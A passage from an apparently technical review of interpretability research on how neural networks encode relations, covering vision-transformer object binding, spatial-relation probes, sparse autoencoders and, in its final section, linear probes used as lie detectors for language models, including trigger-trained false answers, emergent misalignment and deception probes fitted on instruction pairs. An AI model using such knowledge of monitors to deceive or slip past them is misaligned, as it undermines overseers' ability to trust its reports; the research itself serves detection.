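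Each patch may well store its information linearly. Using four identical red cars, Li and colleagues subtracted the activations at one car's patches from those at the corresponding patches of the other three. Projected onto their three directions of greatest variation, the differences formed three linearly separable clusters, one for each of the other cars. The patches of each car seem to share a tag, much like the binding IDs in text. A linear probe could then identify the car from a single patch, and identifying two patches as the same car would mean matching their tags. The tag may consist largely of position, since Li and colleagues prove that only position can make attention treat two identical patches differently.

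The object-identity probe was designed to read such tags and then compare them, and it did worse than the full quadratic probe. This is only weak evidence against tags, because the identity probe may have been harder to fit. It had to number the objects in each photograph, which have no natural order.

### The link to attention

Attention compares patches with the same kind of product as the full quadratic probe, so a model could use sameness to direct attention without storing the answer. Li and colleagues tested this by correlating the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large the correlations were 0.16 and 0.20, so the scores accounted for only about 3–4% of the variation in attention. Attention serves many other purposes, so a low correlation does not rule the idea out. A probe built from the model's own query and key matrices,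 with only a constant fitted, also captured less than the quadratic probe.

They then took the part of each layer 18 activation that the quadratic probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image. After the shuffle, a newly fitted readout's average overlap with the true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing that part with its average over the true object raised the overlap to 37.0%. The drop shows that this part of the activation contains something useful for outlining objects. Showing that the drop is specific to sameness would require a comparison with shuffling an equally large random part.

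### Closeness and class

Patches of one object tend to be neighbours, so a probe could score well just by linking nearby patches. Singal (2026) measured the effect of distance in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*. For large objects in DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the average probability that the probe assigned to "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three patch-widths apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. The training data had equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so an average of 0.50 means that the probe's output favoured neither answer.

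The probe also confused being the same object with being the same kind of object. It was 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, and matching the pairs on distance or object size did not remove the gap. Similarly, in a test image from Li and colleagues, the quadratic probe distinguished two identical red cars in the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, but by the last layer it mostly treated them as one object. The 90.2% score therefore partly reflects closeness and class, and the layer that works best on a street photograph may not be the best for telling identical cars apart.

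The two papers also use "linear" differently. Singal's "linear" probe takes a weighted sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, so it is the same as the diagonal quadratic probe. Singal describes Li and colleagues' result as linear decodability, although they argue the opposite. Readers who compare such studies have to check the formula, because going by the label alone can lead them to the opposite conclusion.

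### A direction for "same"

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, gave vision transformers a task that requires judging sameness as an intermediate step. Each image contains two pairs of coloured shapes, and a pair matches if its two objects have the same colour and the same shape. The model has to decide whether the two pairs show the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or if neither does.

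After extra training on the task, models that started from CLIP and DINOv2 got 98% of new images right. CLIP appeared to work in stages:

1. In the early layers, patches attended mainly to other patches of the same object. Colour and shape occupied separate linear subspaces, and the researchers could change an object's colour for the purposes of the task while leaving its shape alone.
2. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 5.
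3. Attention between the two pairs peaked after that.

A linear probe for whether a pair matched also reached its ceiling at about layer 5. The data set represented every object equally, so adding up colours and shapes would have given a probe little information about whether the pair matched. Most likely, the model had compared the two objects and stored the result in the activations at their patches.

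The probe supplied one direction for "same" and one for "different". When Lepori and colleagues added the "different" direction to the patches of a matching pair at layer 5, the model reliably behaved as if the pair did not match. Adding the direction that agreed with the pair's actual relation had little effect. In deeper layers the probe stayed accurate but the intervention stopped working, presumably because the model had already used the result of the comparison. A monitor could read the relation at any of those layers, but changing the model's judgement would require intervening at the right one.

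Not every successful model had such a direction. Models that started from DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), ImageNet training or MAE classified 88% to 93% of new images correctly, but the same intervention worked much less well on them. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models lack a single representation of "same" that holds regardless of what the objects look like.

Even in CLIP, the comparison generalised only partly. The researchers replaced the colour or shape codes of both objects with invented vectors, identical for a match and different for a mismatch. The model's output followed the change best when the new vectors were sums of two real codes, less well when they were averages of real codes, and not at all when they were random. Success on drawn shapes is also weak evidence of success on other images. On a simpler two-object task, a model that started from DINOv2 scored 99.5%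 on drawn shapes but 48.0% on photorealistic scenes, where chance is 50%. The CLIP model scored 93.9% on those scenes.

### Before and after the comparison

The results for patches and for pairs of shapes are compatible because they concern different stages of a computation. The quadratic probe for patches itself compared two separate activations. In the two-pair task, the model had apparently already made the comparison and stored the result in a form that a linear probe could read.

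Whether a model stores the result of a comparison probably depends on whether its task requires that comparison. The photographs in Li and colleagues' experiments had 1,369 patches each, which form 936,396 pairs. Storing an answer for every pair would be wasteful when attention can compare any two patches on demand. The images in Lepori and colleagues' task had only two relevant pairs, and a model had to judge both to solve the task, so training encouraged it to compute and keep those judgements.

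A model trained from scratch can easily lack one of the stages, and one such model stayed at chance on the two-pair task. An extra training objective that encouraged separate codes for colour and shape raised its accuracy to 54.4%, and one that encouraged attention within objects, then within pairs, then between pairs left it at 50.1%. With both objectives, it reached 94.1%. Linearly readable attributes were not enough for the model to learn the relation, but they helped a great deal when it also had an attention pattern suited to comparing them.

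### Directions with shared parts

Writing relations into one activation can take a large number of directions. The linear probes for Othello-GPT use a separate direction for each combination of 64 squares and three states (mine, theirs or empty), which makes 192. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions are built from common parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map M that turns the activation h into a matrix:

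score(square, state) = rᵀ·M(h)·f

This probe resembles the quadratic probes for image patches, but it is still a linear readout. After fitting, r and f are fixed, so the score for a given square and state is a weighted sum of the entries of h. The probe computes the weights by multiplying the square's vector by the state's vector, and it never multiplies one part of the activation by another.

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe matched the 99% accuracy of the separate linear probes while using 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. Many sets of directions can be compressed to some extent, so Lee and colleagues also applied standard low-rank compression to the linear probes. The compressed probes reached only 85% accuracy with about the same number of weights, so the division into squares and states captures structure in the directions that generic compression misses.

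The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, although the probe received no information about which squares are adjacent. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board, a clearly higher share than for probes fitted to randomly coloured boards or to artificial activations. Changing a square's state through the shared parts altered the network's predicted moves as intended, with close to zero errors, as did pushing along the separate linear directions.

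These results do not show how Othello-GPT produces the directions, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself combines square and colour vectors in this way. With 64 numbers per square, the probe could reproduce any set of 192 directions, so only the compressed versions are informative. A harder test would leave some combinations of square and state out of the fitting and predict their directions from the shared parts. If that also worked for language models, it might help with the "doctor" and "driver" role probes, where a direction fitted on some people transferred poorly to others.

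### "Left of" and "near"

Some spatial relations need no product at all. Suppose an activation contains the horizontal positions of a dog and a cat, each along its own direction, with larger numbers further to the right. The dog is to the left of the cat exactly when

cat's position − dog's position > 0

and this is a linear probe. Whether the animals are *near* each other depends on the absolute difference of the same two numbers. If each animal can stand only at the left edge (−1) or the right edge (+1), they are near each other when the product of their positions is +1, and the four-case proof rules out a linear readout from the positions alone. "Left of" and "near" both relate the same two objects, but only "near" has the structure of a match.

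An experiment on vision-language models, which pass a vision encoder's output to a language model, fits this distinction. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid and recorded the activation at the object's name in the question. For each cell, they averaged the activations over many objects and subtracted the overall mean. The resulting vectors formed a rough grid.

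Adding the vector for a cell on the right to an object's name made "right" a more likely answer, whichever answer was originally correct. When the question was about distance, adding the same vector made "far" more likely if the other object was on the left and less likely if it was on the right. We would expect this if the model stores the two positions linearly and later layers work out the distance.

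Across 11 models, adding vectors chosen to reverse the answer about left and right did so in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The added vectors were several times as long as the activations, so part of the effect may be plain disruption, as the result for random vectors suggests.

Where a probe reads from matters as much as it does in text. Kang and colleagues swapped activations between an image and its mirror image. The answer changed when they swapped the activations of the image patches in early layers, of only the object names in a narrow band of middle layers, or of all the text in later layers. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) exchanged whole strips of patches between images so that the colours stayed the same and only the order changed. The results indicate that background patches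 also carry information about the order of objects, so a probe restricted to the objects' own patches could miss some of it. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) suggests a chain from the vision encoder's position code, through the image patches, to the middle layers of the language model, but does not test the whole chain.

### A worker and an excavator

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, probed the same vision-language models for both objects and their spatial relation, to find out why such models raise false alarms about workers being struck by excavators. Zhou erased the workers from photographs of building sites and pasted the same worker back in twice, once near the excavator and once far from it. This produced 355 pairs of images that differ almost only in where the worker stands.

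The linear probes read the average activation over all tokens. Both images of a pair were always on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a relation probe could not succeed by recognising the scene. The best scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Target | Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| worker present | 194 ordinary photographs | 1.000 |
| excavator present | the same photographs | 0.999 |
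| worker near excavator | 710 edited images | 0.82 |

In a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, the relation probe reached 0.91.

The lower score for the relation is not good evidence that relations are harder to read than attributes, because the probes used different images. The photographs without an excavator all came from one collection and the scenes with both objects came from another, so the excavator probe could have scored well partly by detecting which collection an image came from. The worker was also harder to see in the edited images. When asked directly, Qwen answered that a worker was visible in only 61.7% of them, so some of the relation probe's errors may have occurred because the worker was not represented at all.

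The relation score could also be too high. Qwen detected the worker in 68.7% of the near images but only 54.6% of the far ones, so the worker's visibility alone partly predicts the label. The far position was the most distant one available, which probably put the worker towards the edge of the frame more often. A fair comparison would use an attribute of the same edited images, such as whether the worker stands in the left half, and would add a nonlinear probe for both targets, since Zhou reports only linear ones.

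A linear probe applied to averaged activations gives the average of the scores it would give each token separately. Unless it relies on shortcuts, it can therefore detect nearness only if individual activations already contain the result of a comparison between the objects. The probe's score reached about 0.70 in the vision encoder and peaked at 0.82 at layer 21 of the language model's 28 layers, which is consistent with the model working out the relation along the way. At that layer, the best single sparse autoencoder feature for the relation scored only 0.548. The best features for the worker and the excavator, at other layers, scored 0.857 and 0.826.

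Both models encoded more about the relation than their answers reflected. Qwen labeled 74% of the scenes with a distant worker hazardous, and InternVL labeled all of them hazardous. In Qwen, adding a distant worker to an empty scene raised the score for "hazard" by 1.48, and moving that worker next to the machine raised it by another 0.62. The corresponding increases for InternVL were 3.26 and 1.03. The presence of both objects therefore affected the score more than their arrangement did.

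Zhou then swapped Qwen's final-token activations between the near and far images, which reversed the difference between their hazard scores. The effect was largest at layer 26. The swap locates the information that matters for the answer, but it replaces the entire activation, so it does not show that Qwen uses the probe's direction. Removing the eight attention heads most associated with the relation reduced the difference by only about 11%. Steering against a direction that distinguished false alarms from correct answers changed almost nothing.

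One correction did help, in which Zhou pushed the final activation away from "hazard" only when the relation probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then cleared 57.5% of the far scenes, up from 21.7%, while still flagging 77.5% of the near ones, down from 85.6%. Raising the alarm threshold until Qwen flagged the same share of near scenes would have cleared only 35.5% of the far ones. The correction had no effect on InternVL's answers.

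Using the relation probe's output directly as the answer worked even better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.746 against 0.675 for the corrected model. But this held only for the edited images. On 140 unedited photographs, half of which showed a worker inside an excavator's operating radius, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.521.

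## Sparse autoencoders and features that are not single directions

Fitting a linear probe requires labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then try to interpret each one. An SAE could therefore find a relation that nobody had thought to probe for, but its training does not specifically reward finding relations.

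### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Given an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W·h + c)

ĥ = D·z + b

where W and D are matrices and b and c are constant vectors. The entries of z are called *latents*, and there are usually many more of them than entries in h. Each latent has its own direction, a column of D. The output ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus the constant b. Training minimises

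‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·R(z)

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty on activity, such as the number of latents above zero or the sum of their values, and λ sets its weight. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest latents, setting the rest to zero.

Each latent in an ordinary SAE is a linear probe followed by a threshold, but its direction is learned to help reconstruct activations rather than fitted to labels. A direction that accounts for little of the variation in activations may therefore get no latent, even if a probe trained with labels would find it easily. The XORs that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B accounted for little of this variation, so latents for them would do little to improve an SAE's reconstruction.

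The output is also a sum, so it has no order, like the sum of the duck and capybara vectors. Listing the active latents for a text gives an unordered set, often called a *bag of features*.

### Latents for combinations

An SAE can get around this by giving a combination its own latent, and the pressure towards sparsity can encourage it to do so. Take the belief s and the assertion a from the bridge example, stored as h = s·u + a·v, and let u and v have length 1 and meet at a right angle. Two dictionaries of four latents both rebuild h perfectly:

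- One latent each for "believes safe", "believes unsafe", "asserts safe" and "asserts unsafe". Every text activates two latents with a value of 1.
- One latent for each combination of belief and assertion, such as (u + v)/√2 for "believes safe and asserts safe". Every text activates one latent with a value of √2, or about 1.41.

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents (one against two) or adds up their values (1.41 against 2). It has one latent for each kind of mismatch, so the sum of the two detects any mismatch. No linear probe on h can do this, but a linear probe on the SAE latents can, because the ReLUs make it a nonlinear probe on h.

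This works well for two features, but 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, so a real dictionary has room for only some of them. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a combination such as "inspiring architecture" may be too rare for an SAE to learn, even if both parts have their own latents. They call such hidden information *dark matter*. Binding tags could be another case, because they only have to differ from each other within a text and need not form any pattern across texts that an SAE could learn.

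The opposite problem is duplication. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

new activation = x + A·y

where x belongs to the current token, y to the previous one, and A is a matrix. If toxic content has the direction v, it now appears along v when the current token is toxic and along A·v when the previous one is. With m features in the model, an SAE would find about 2m directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates *echo features*. In a sense the SAE has found the relation here, since the two directions differ in role, like "duck on top" and "duck below". But a researcher who doesn't know A sees two apparently unrelated latents for toxicity, and removing one of them may leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

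### An address that the dictionary misses

Wattenberg and Viégas had no experimental evidence that this happens and called for tests on small models. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports such a test, and a team member's write-up, *Investigating Relational Composition*, gives most of the numbers. The team trained a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs. Each prompt listed five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. The prompt then gave one relation and one entity, and the model had to supply the matching second entity. The model got every test prompt right.

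At each comma, one attention head in the first layer writes an *address*, which records the fact's first entity and its relation, and another writes the answer. The second layer compares the question with the addresses and copies the answer from the one that matches. A linear probe identified the full address, out of 1,000 possible pairs, with 100% accuracy. The address was also very close to a plain sum,

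address ≈ average + entity vector + relation vector

which accounted for 99.8% of the variance between pairs.

The model also uses the address. The team copied the right fact's address onto a different fact and corrupted the original. On average, the model's score for the wrong answer went from 24.46 below its score for the right answer to 24.49 above it.

The team then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, of which eight were active on average. The SAEs rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, and the model still solved the task when it ran on the rebuilt versions. To see whether single latents matched the model's variables, the team picked the best latent for each possible value and averaged the F1 scores:

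| Variable | Where | Linear probe accuracy | Best single latent (mean F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| entity in the address | output of the address head | 100% | 0.585 |
| relation in the address | output of the address head | 100% | 0.778 |
| full address | after the first layer | 100% | 0.195 |
| answer | after the first layer | 100% | 0.958 |

The 0.195 is less bad than it looks, because even an ideal dictionary could score low on full addresses. Since the address is a sum, an ideal dictionary would have one latent per entity and one per relation, and none for full addresses. With 100 entities and 10 relations, a perfect latent for an entity would be active for ten addresses and get an F1 of only 0.18 on each. The separate scores for entities and relations are better evidence of failure, since an ideal dictionary would score 1 on both.

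So this relation is linearly decodable and the model relies on it, but the SAE's dictionary fails to isolate it. The information should still be linearly readable from all the latents together, because a weighted sum of the entries of ĥ is also a weighted sum of the latents, but it is spread over latents that don't individually correspond to an entity or a relation. The limit of eight active latents may have contributed. Each comma needs only about three (entity, relation and answer), so training put little pressure on the SAE to find the most compact description.

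### Order as an amount

A model can also store a relation in how strongly its features are active. *Order by Scale* reports a small attention-only transformer that represents the order of two inputs by their relative weights in a sum. With made-up numbers, "x, then y" might become 0.7x + 0.3y, and "y, then x" might become 0.3x + 0.7y. The same two features are active either way, so a list of active latents would be the same for both orders.

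A linear probe can read both the presence and the position of x from a single direction. If x and y are orthogonal unit vectors, the score x·h is 0.7 when x comes first, 0.3 when it comes second and 0 when it is absent. A low threshold on this score detects whether x is present, and a higher one detects whether it comes first.

SAEs can also capture relations, provided that researchers look at the values of the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on the same toy model. In one SAE, the value of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. The absolute correlation was below 0.004 for 98% of the latents. Scaling the highly correlated latent made the model swap the order in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those for which the latent was active. The latent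 was therefore inactive for about a third of the outputs, so even in this SAE a single latent does not represent the whole relation.

### Adding an adjective

In a real language model, the set of active latents is less predictable. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding an adjective typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active at the noun, and the share grew with each extra adjective. If latents simply added up, those for "shovel" would have stayed active and some for "yellow" would have joined them, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. SAEs trained on artificial activations with known features didn't have this problem if they were wide enough.

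In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these had dropped to around zero at the noun and were not pushed strongly in the opposite direction. Bolik and colleagues considered whether a more specific latent had replaced a general one, but SAEs designed to prevent such replacement showed similar losses. Some of the lost latents may have been mostly unrelated to shovels, since the noun follows "a" in one prompt and "yellow" in the other.

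This is a problem for detecting a relation by checking whether several latents are active together, because the combination itself can switch one of them off.

### Four relations between words

Most of the evidence so far comes from toy models or single nouns. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) applied linear probes and SAEs to relations between word meanings in three language models. The dataset had 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, all put into sentences such as "The word A relates to B". The probe was trained to classify each pair into one of these five classes from the average activation over all tokens. No word appeared in both the training and the test data.

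For the SAE experiments, they fitted a probe on the latents and selected those with the largest weights for each relation. They then copied these latents into unrelated pairs, to see whether the probe would switch to the relation, and removed them from related pairs, to see whether it would stop recognising them. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, were:

| Relation | Example | Best probe accuracy | Increase in pairs given this label after copying | Pairs that lost the right label after removal |
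|---|---|---|---|---|
| antonymy | happy, sad | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| hyponymy (more specific) | dog, beagle | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| hypernymy (more general) | dog, animal | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| synonymy | happy, joyful | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Antonymy was the easiest relation in all three models. Diera and Scherp describe synonymy as the hardest, but in Llama its best score was almost the same as hypernymy's, and its average over layers was higher (0.72 against 0.66). Synonymy is the closest of the four to a match, so a low score fits the idea that matches are hard to read. Antonymy's high score doesn't fit, because antonymy also depends on comparing two meanings. The score may be high because many antonyms differ by a prefix such as "un-", which a probe can detect in one word without any comparison.

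A word-swap test also suggests that the probes relied partly on cues of this kind. Diera and Scherp swapped the two words in each pair and changed the label to match, so that a hyponym pair became a hypernym pair and vice versa. In Llama, the swap lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.81 on the original hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 on the original hyponym pairs. A probe that used only the direction of the relation should have done equally well on the original and swapped pairs.

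No relation was reducible to a single latent. The Llama experiments used 256 of 32,768 latents per relation, and probe accuracy had no sharp peak at any one layer. Diera and Scherp call hyponymy compact and hypernymy redundant, because hypernymy's latents were good at creating the signal but removing them did less damage. The shares in the table are similar for hypernymy and hyponymy (0.35 and 0.41). The contrast is clearer in the probe's margin over the next-best relation, which fell by 0.18 standardised units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy.

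Diera and Scherp stress that all these effects are on the probe. They did not measure whether Llama's own output changed. They also chose the latents for their weight in the probe, so it is not very surprising that changing them changed the probe's output. Changing random sets of latents had less than a tenth of the effect, and in the two smaller models even the selected latents had weak or unstable effects.

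### Adding products or labels to an SAE

One proposed repair is to let latents multiply. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder but changed the reconstruction to

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ

with a further term for triples. Here dᵢ is the direction for latent i, and dᵢⱼ is an extra direction that counts only when latents i and j are both active. An ordinary SAE has to represent "Starbucks" either with a latent of its own or as "star" plus "coffee", which would look the same in a text that merely mentions both. With products, the two latents can combine into something new. To keep the number of weights manageable, all pairs share a small set of extra directions.

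The best single latents from this design classified texts better than those from ordinary SAEs, by about 8 F1 points on average across four models. The gain was smallest in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four, at 0.7 to 4.7 points. Koromilas and colleagues also found that the strength of an interaction barely correlated (0.06) with how often the two latents occurred together, so the products don't just reflect which words tend to appear in the same text. But the classification tasks tested for attributes such as topic, language and sentiment, so the improvement does not show that the method finds relations any better.

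*AlignSAE* (2025) instead reserves one latent for each relation and trains it with labels, leaving the other latents unsupervised. This should give cleaner latents for the chosen relations, but it cannot be used to discover relations that nobody has labelled.

### Days on a circle

SAEs also split some attributes across several directions, so a concept that is split this way is not necessarily a relation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for attributes that need more than one direction. They grouped SAE directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle.

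Engels and colleagues count a concept as two-dimensional only if it cannot be split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle cannot be split in either way because the position along one axis always limits the position along the other. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that the models use them to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

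An SAE could represent the circle of days by using the same few directions for every day, but this would keep several latents active at once. Sparsity instead favours many latents that each cover a short stretch of the circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the first solution *capture* and the second *tiling*. (A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface.) They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures.

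The SAEs mostly learned a mixture of the two, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*, where many partly redundant latents each cover some region of the curve. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a concept well beyond the number of dimensions it occupies. For calendar years, some latents tracked the last digit and became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. One of these latents alone would give a poor idea of the concept, and pushing an activation along it may move the activation off the curve.

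Researchers can still reconstruct these shapes from groups of latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) rebuilt the structure of the months from twelve month latents, and takes this as evidence that such shapes are compatible with one-dimensional features. Finding the right group is harder without knowing the concept. In tests on colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups from the similarity of the latents' directions, the method that Engels and colleagues had used. Statistics on which latents are often active together, and which rarely are, worked better. They also revealed a group that nobody had labelled, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

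### What each design can detect

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the type of SAE determines which concepts it can isolate. The key is the region of activation space in which a latent is active:

| SAE type | A latent is active when | Concepts that no flat boundary separates | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | h is on one side of a flat boundary | no | yes |
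| JumpReLU (with a learned threshold) | h is on one side of a flat boundary | no | yes |
| TopK | its value is among the k largest | partly | no |

TopK latents compete to be active, so their active regions can have more complicated shapes, but the fixed k makes the SAE use the same number of latents for simple and complex concepts. Hindupur and colleagues designed another type of SAE, SpaDE, to handle both complicated shapes and concepts that differ in complexity.

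In the bridge example, the first two rows mean that no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can be active for both mismatches and nothing else. A TopK latent might be, because latents compete for the top k places, but training would discourage it because the activations for the two mismatches, v − u and u − v, point in opposite directions, and one latent with a positive value cannot reconstruct both. We can realistically hope for a separate latent for each kind of mismatch.

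### Multi-dimensional and nonlinear

Whether the circular representation of days of the week shows that attributes can be nonlinear too depends on what "nonlinear" means. In a footnote, Engels and colleagues explain that their circles are linear in that they lie in a flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two further claims, that a model represents features linearly and that later computation can access them linearly. The second claim matters more for a monitor.

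A linear probe can read a day from a circle without difficulty. Place each day at an angle θ, so that the activation contains cos θ and sin θ along two directions. For Thursday, at the fixed angle T, the probe is

score = cos T · cos θ + sin T · sin θ = cos(θ − T)

This is a weighted sum of two entries, because cos T and sin T are constants. The score is 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Thursday from the rest. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that each single day is linearly separable even though the days as a whole may not fit on one line.

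A linear probe can read from the circle whether the day is Saturday or Sunday, but not whether it is Monday, Wednesday or Friday, because a straight line cuts the circle into two arcs and those three days are not next to each other. The second question is still about an attribute of a single day, but answering it from these two coordinates takes a nonlinear probe.

For a relation, suppose that a text mentions two days and the activation contains a separate circle for each, with angles θ₁ and θ₂. The natural score for "the same day" is

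cos(θ₁ − θ₂) = cos θ₁ · cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ · sin θ₂

This is the Thursday formula with a second variable in place of the constant T, so it contains products of entries. If all pairs of days are equally common, any linear probe on the two circles gives matching and non-matching pairs the same average score, so no threshold can separate them.

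## Belief against assertion: probes for lies

Most researchers who build lie detectors for language models define a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. It doesn't matter whether the statement is actually false. Take again the model that asserts that a bridge is safe:

| The model believes the bridge is | The bridge is actually | The assertion is |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | honest and true |
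| safe | unsafe | an error |
| unsafe | unsafe | a lie |
| unsafe | safe | a lie that happens to be true |

A lie detector has to compare an assertion with the model's own belief. If it checked the assertion against the facts instead, it would flag honest mistakes and miss lies that happen to be true. A linear probe can't compare assertion with belief from those two features alone.

A speaker can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a court hearing in which an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that the company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account. Bronston's assertion matched his own belief but led the examiner to a different one.

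We shouldn't expect a lie detector to catch misleading truths, and Berger found that truth probes catch only some of them. Berger fitted linear probes on true and false statements in three small models, then applied them to an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth for each of 97 questions. The probes flagged 79–84% of the lies, 47–57% of the misleading truths and 18–28% of the honest answers. When Berger fitted and tested probes on short dialogues instead of bare statements, the rate for misleading truths rose to 64–82%. Berger suggests that these probes may respond to deceptiveness as well as falsity. Another possibility is that they just respond to bad answers. For example, the misleading truth for a question about what hippopotamuses eat was a remark about the prey of African predators.

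### How studies establish a belief

Researchers can't look up what a model believes, so in most studies they ask it the same question twice. They first ask neutrally and treat the answer as the model's belief, so "belief" here means roughly what a model says when it has no reason to say anything else. They then ask again with some pressure, incentive or instruction to lie, and count the new answer as a lie if it contradicts the first. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, pairs each prompt that pressures the model with another that elicits its belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

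Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that pressure in the prompt may change the model's belief as well as its answer. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity, then "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, but the two-question method would label it a lie.

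Role-play causes a related problem. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who would most likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI safety researchers. It is unclear whether Gemini was lying or only playing a part, as an actor does when saying something false on stage.

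A model can also give a false answer by reflex. For example, researchers can train it to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may then have learned only the trigger, or even that the trigger changes which answer is right. Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, where a model acts to make someone believe something false. They think that telling this apart from a reflex takes further experiments, such as changing what the model has reason to believe about the user and checking whether its behaviour changes too. Looking instead for statements the model believes are false avoids the question of intent, but it still requires knowing what the model believes.

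In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used truth probes to score false claims that people of the time accepted. They set the average score of false statements to 0 and that of true statements to 1. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, and they report that prompting also had little effect. They also tested a model with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior caused by training on narrow harmful data. In that model, the scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. It also defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned historical figures.

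So a model can usually play Darwin without coming to represent Darwin's errors as true. This is reassuring for studies that use well-known facts, but it doesn't settle the Qwen case, because a model gets a lot of evidence about DNA in training and perhaps not much about its own name. The personas also had some effect, since false claims the character would have accepted scored higher than similar ones the character would have rejected. It is also a little circular to use truth probes to defend belief labels that are meant to test such probes.

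### A probe fitted on instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, produced the best-known positive result. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, describe the recipe in detail:

1. Take a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
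2. Place it in the model's turn after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world."
3. Place the same statement after the same instruction with "deceptive" instead of "honest".
4. Record the activations at every token of the statement except the last five, so that the text stops before it commits to a claim.
5. Fit a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received.

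The researcher scores a new response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted a second probe on simple role-playing scenarios in which a character lies or tells the truth.

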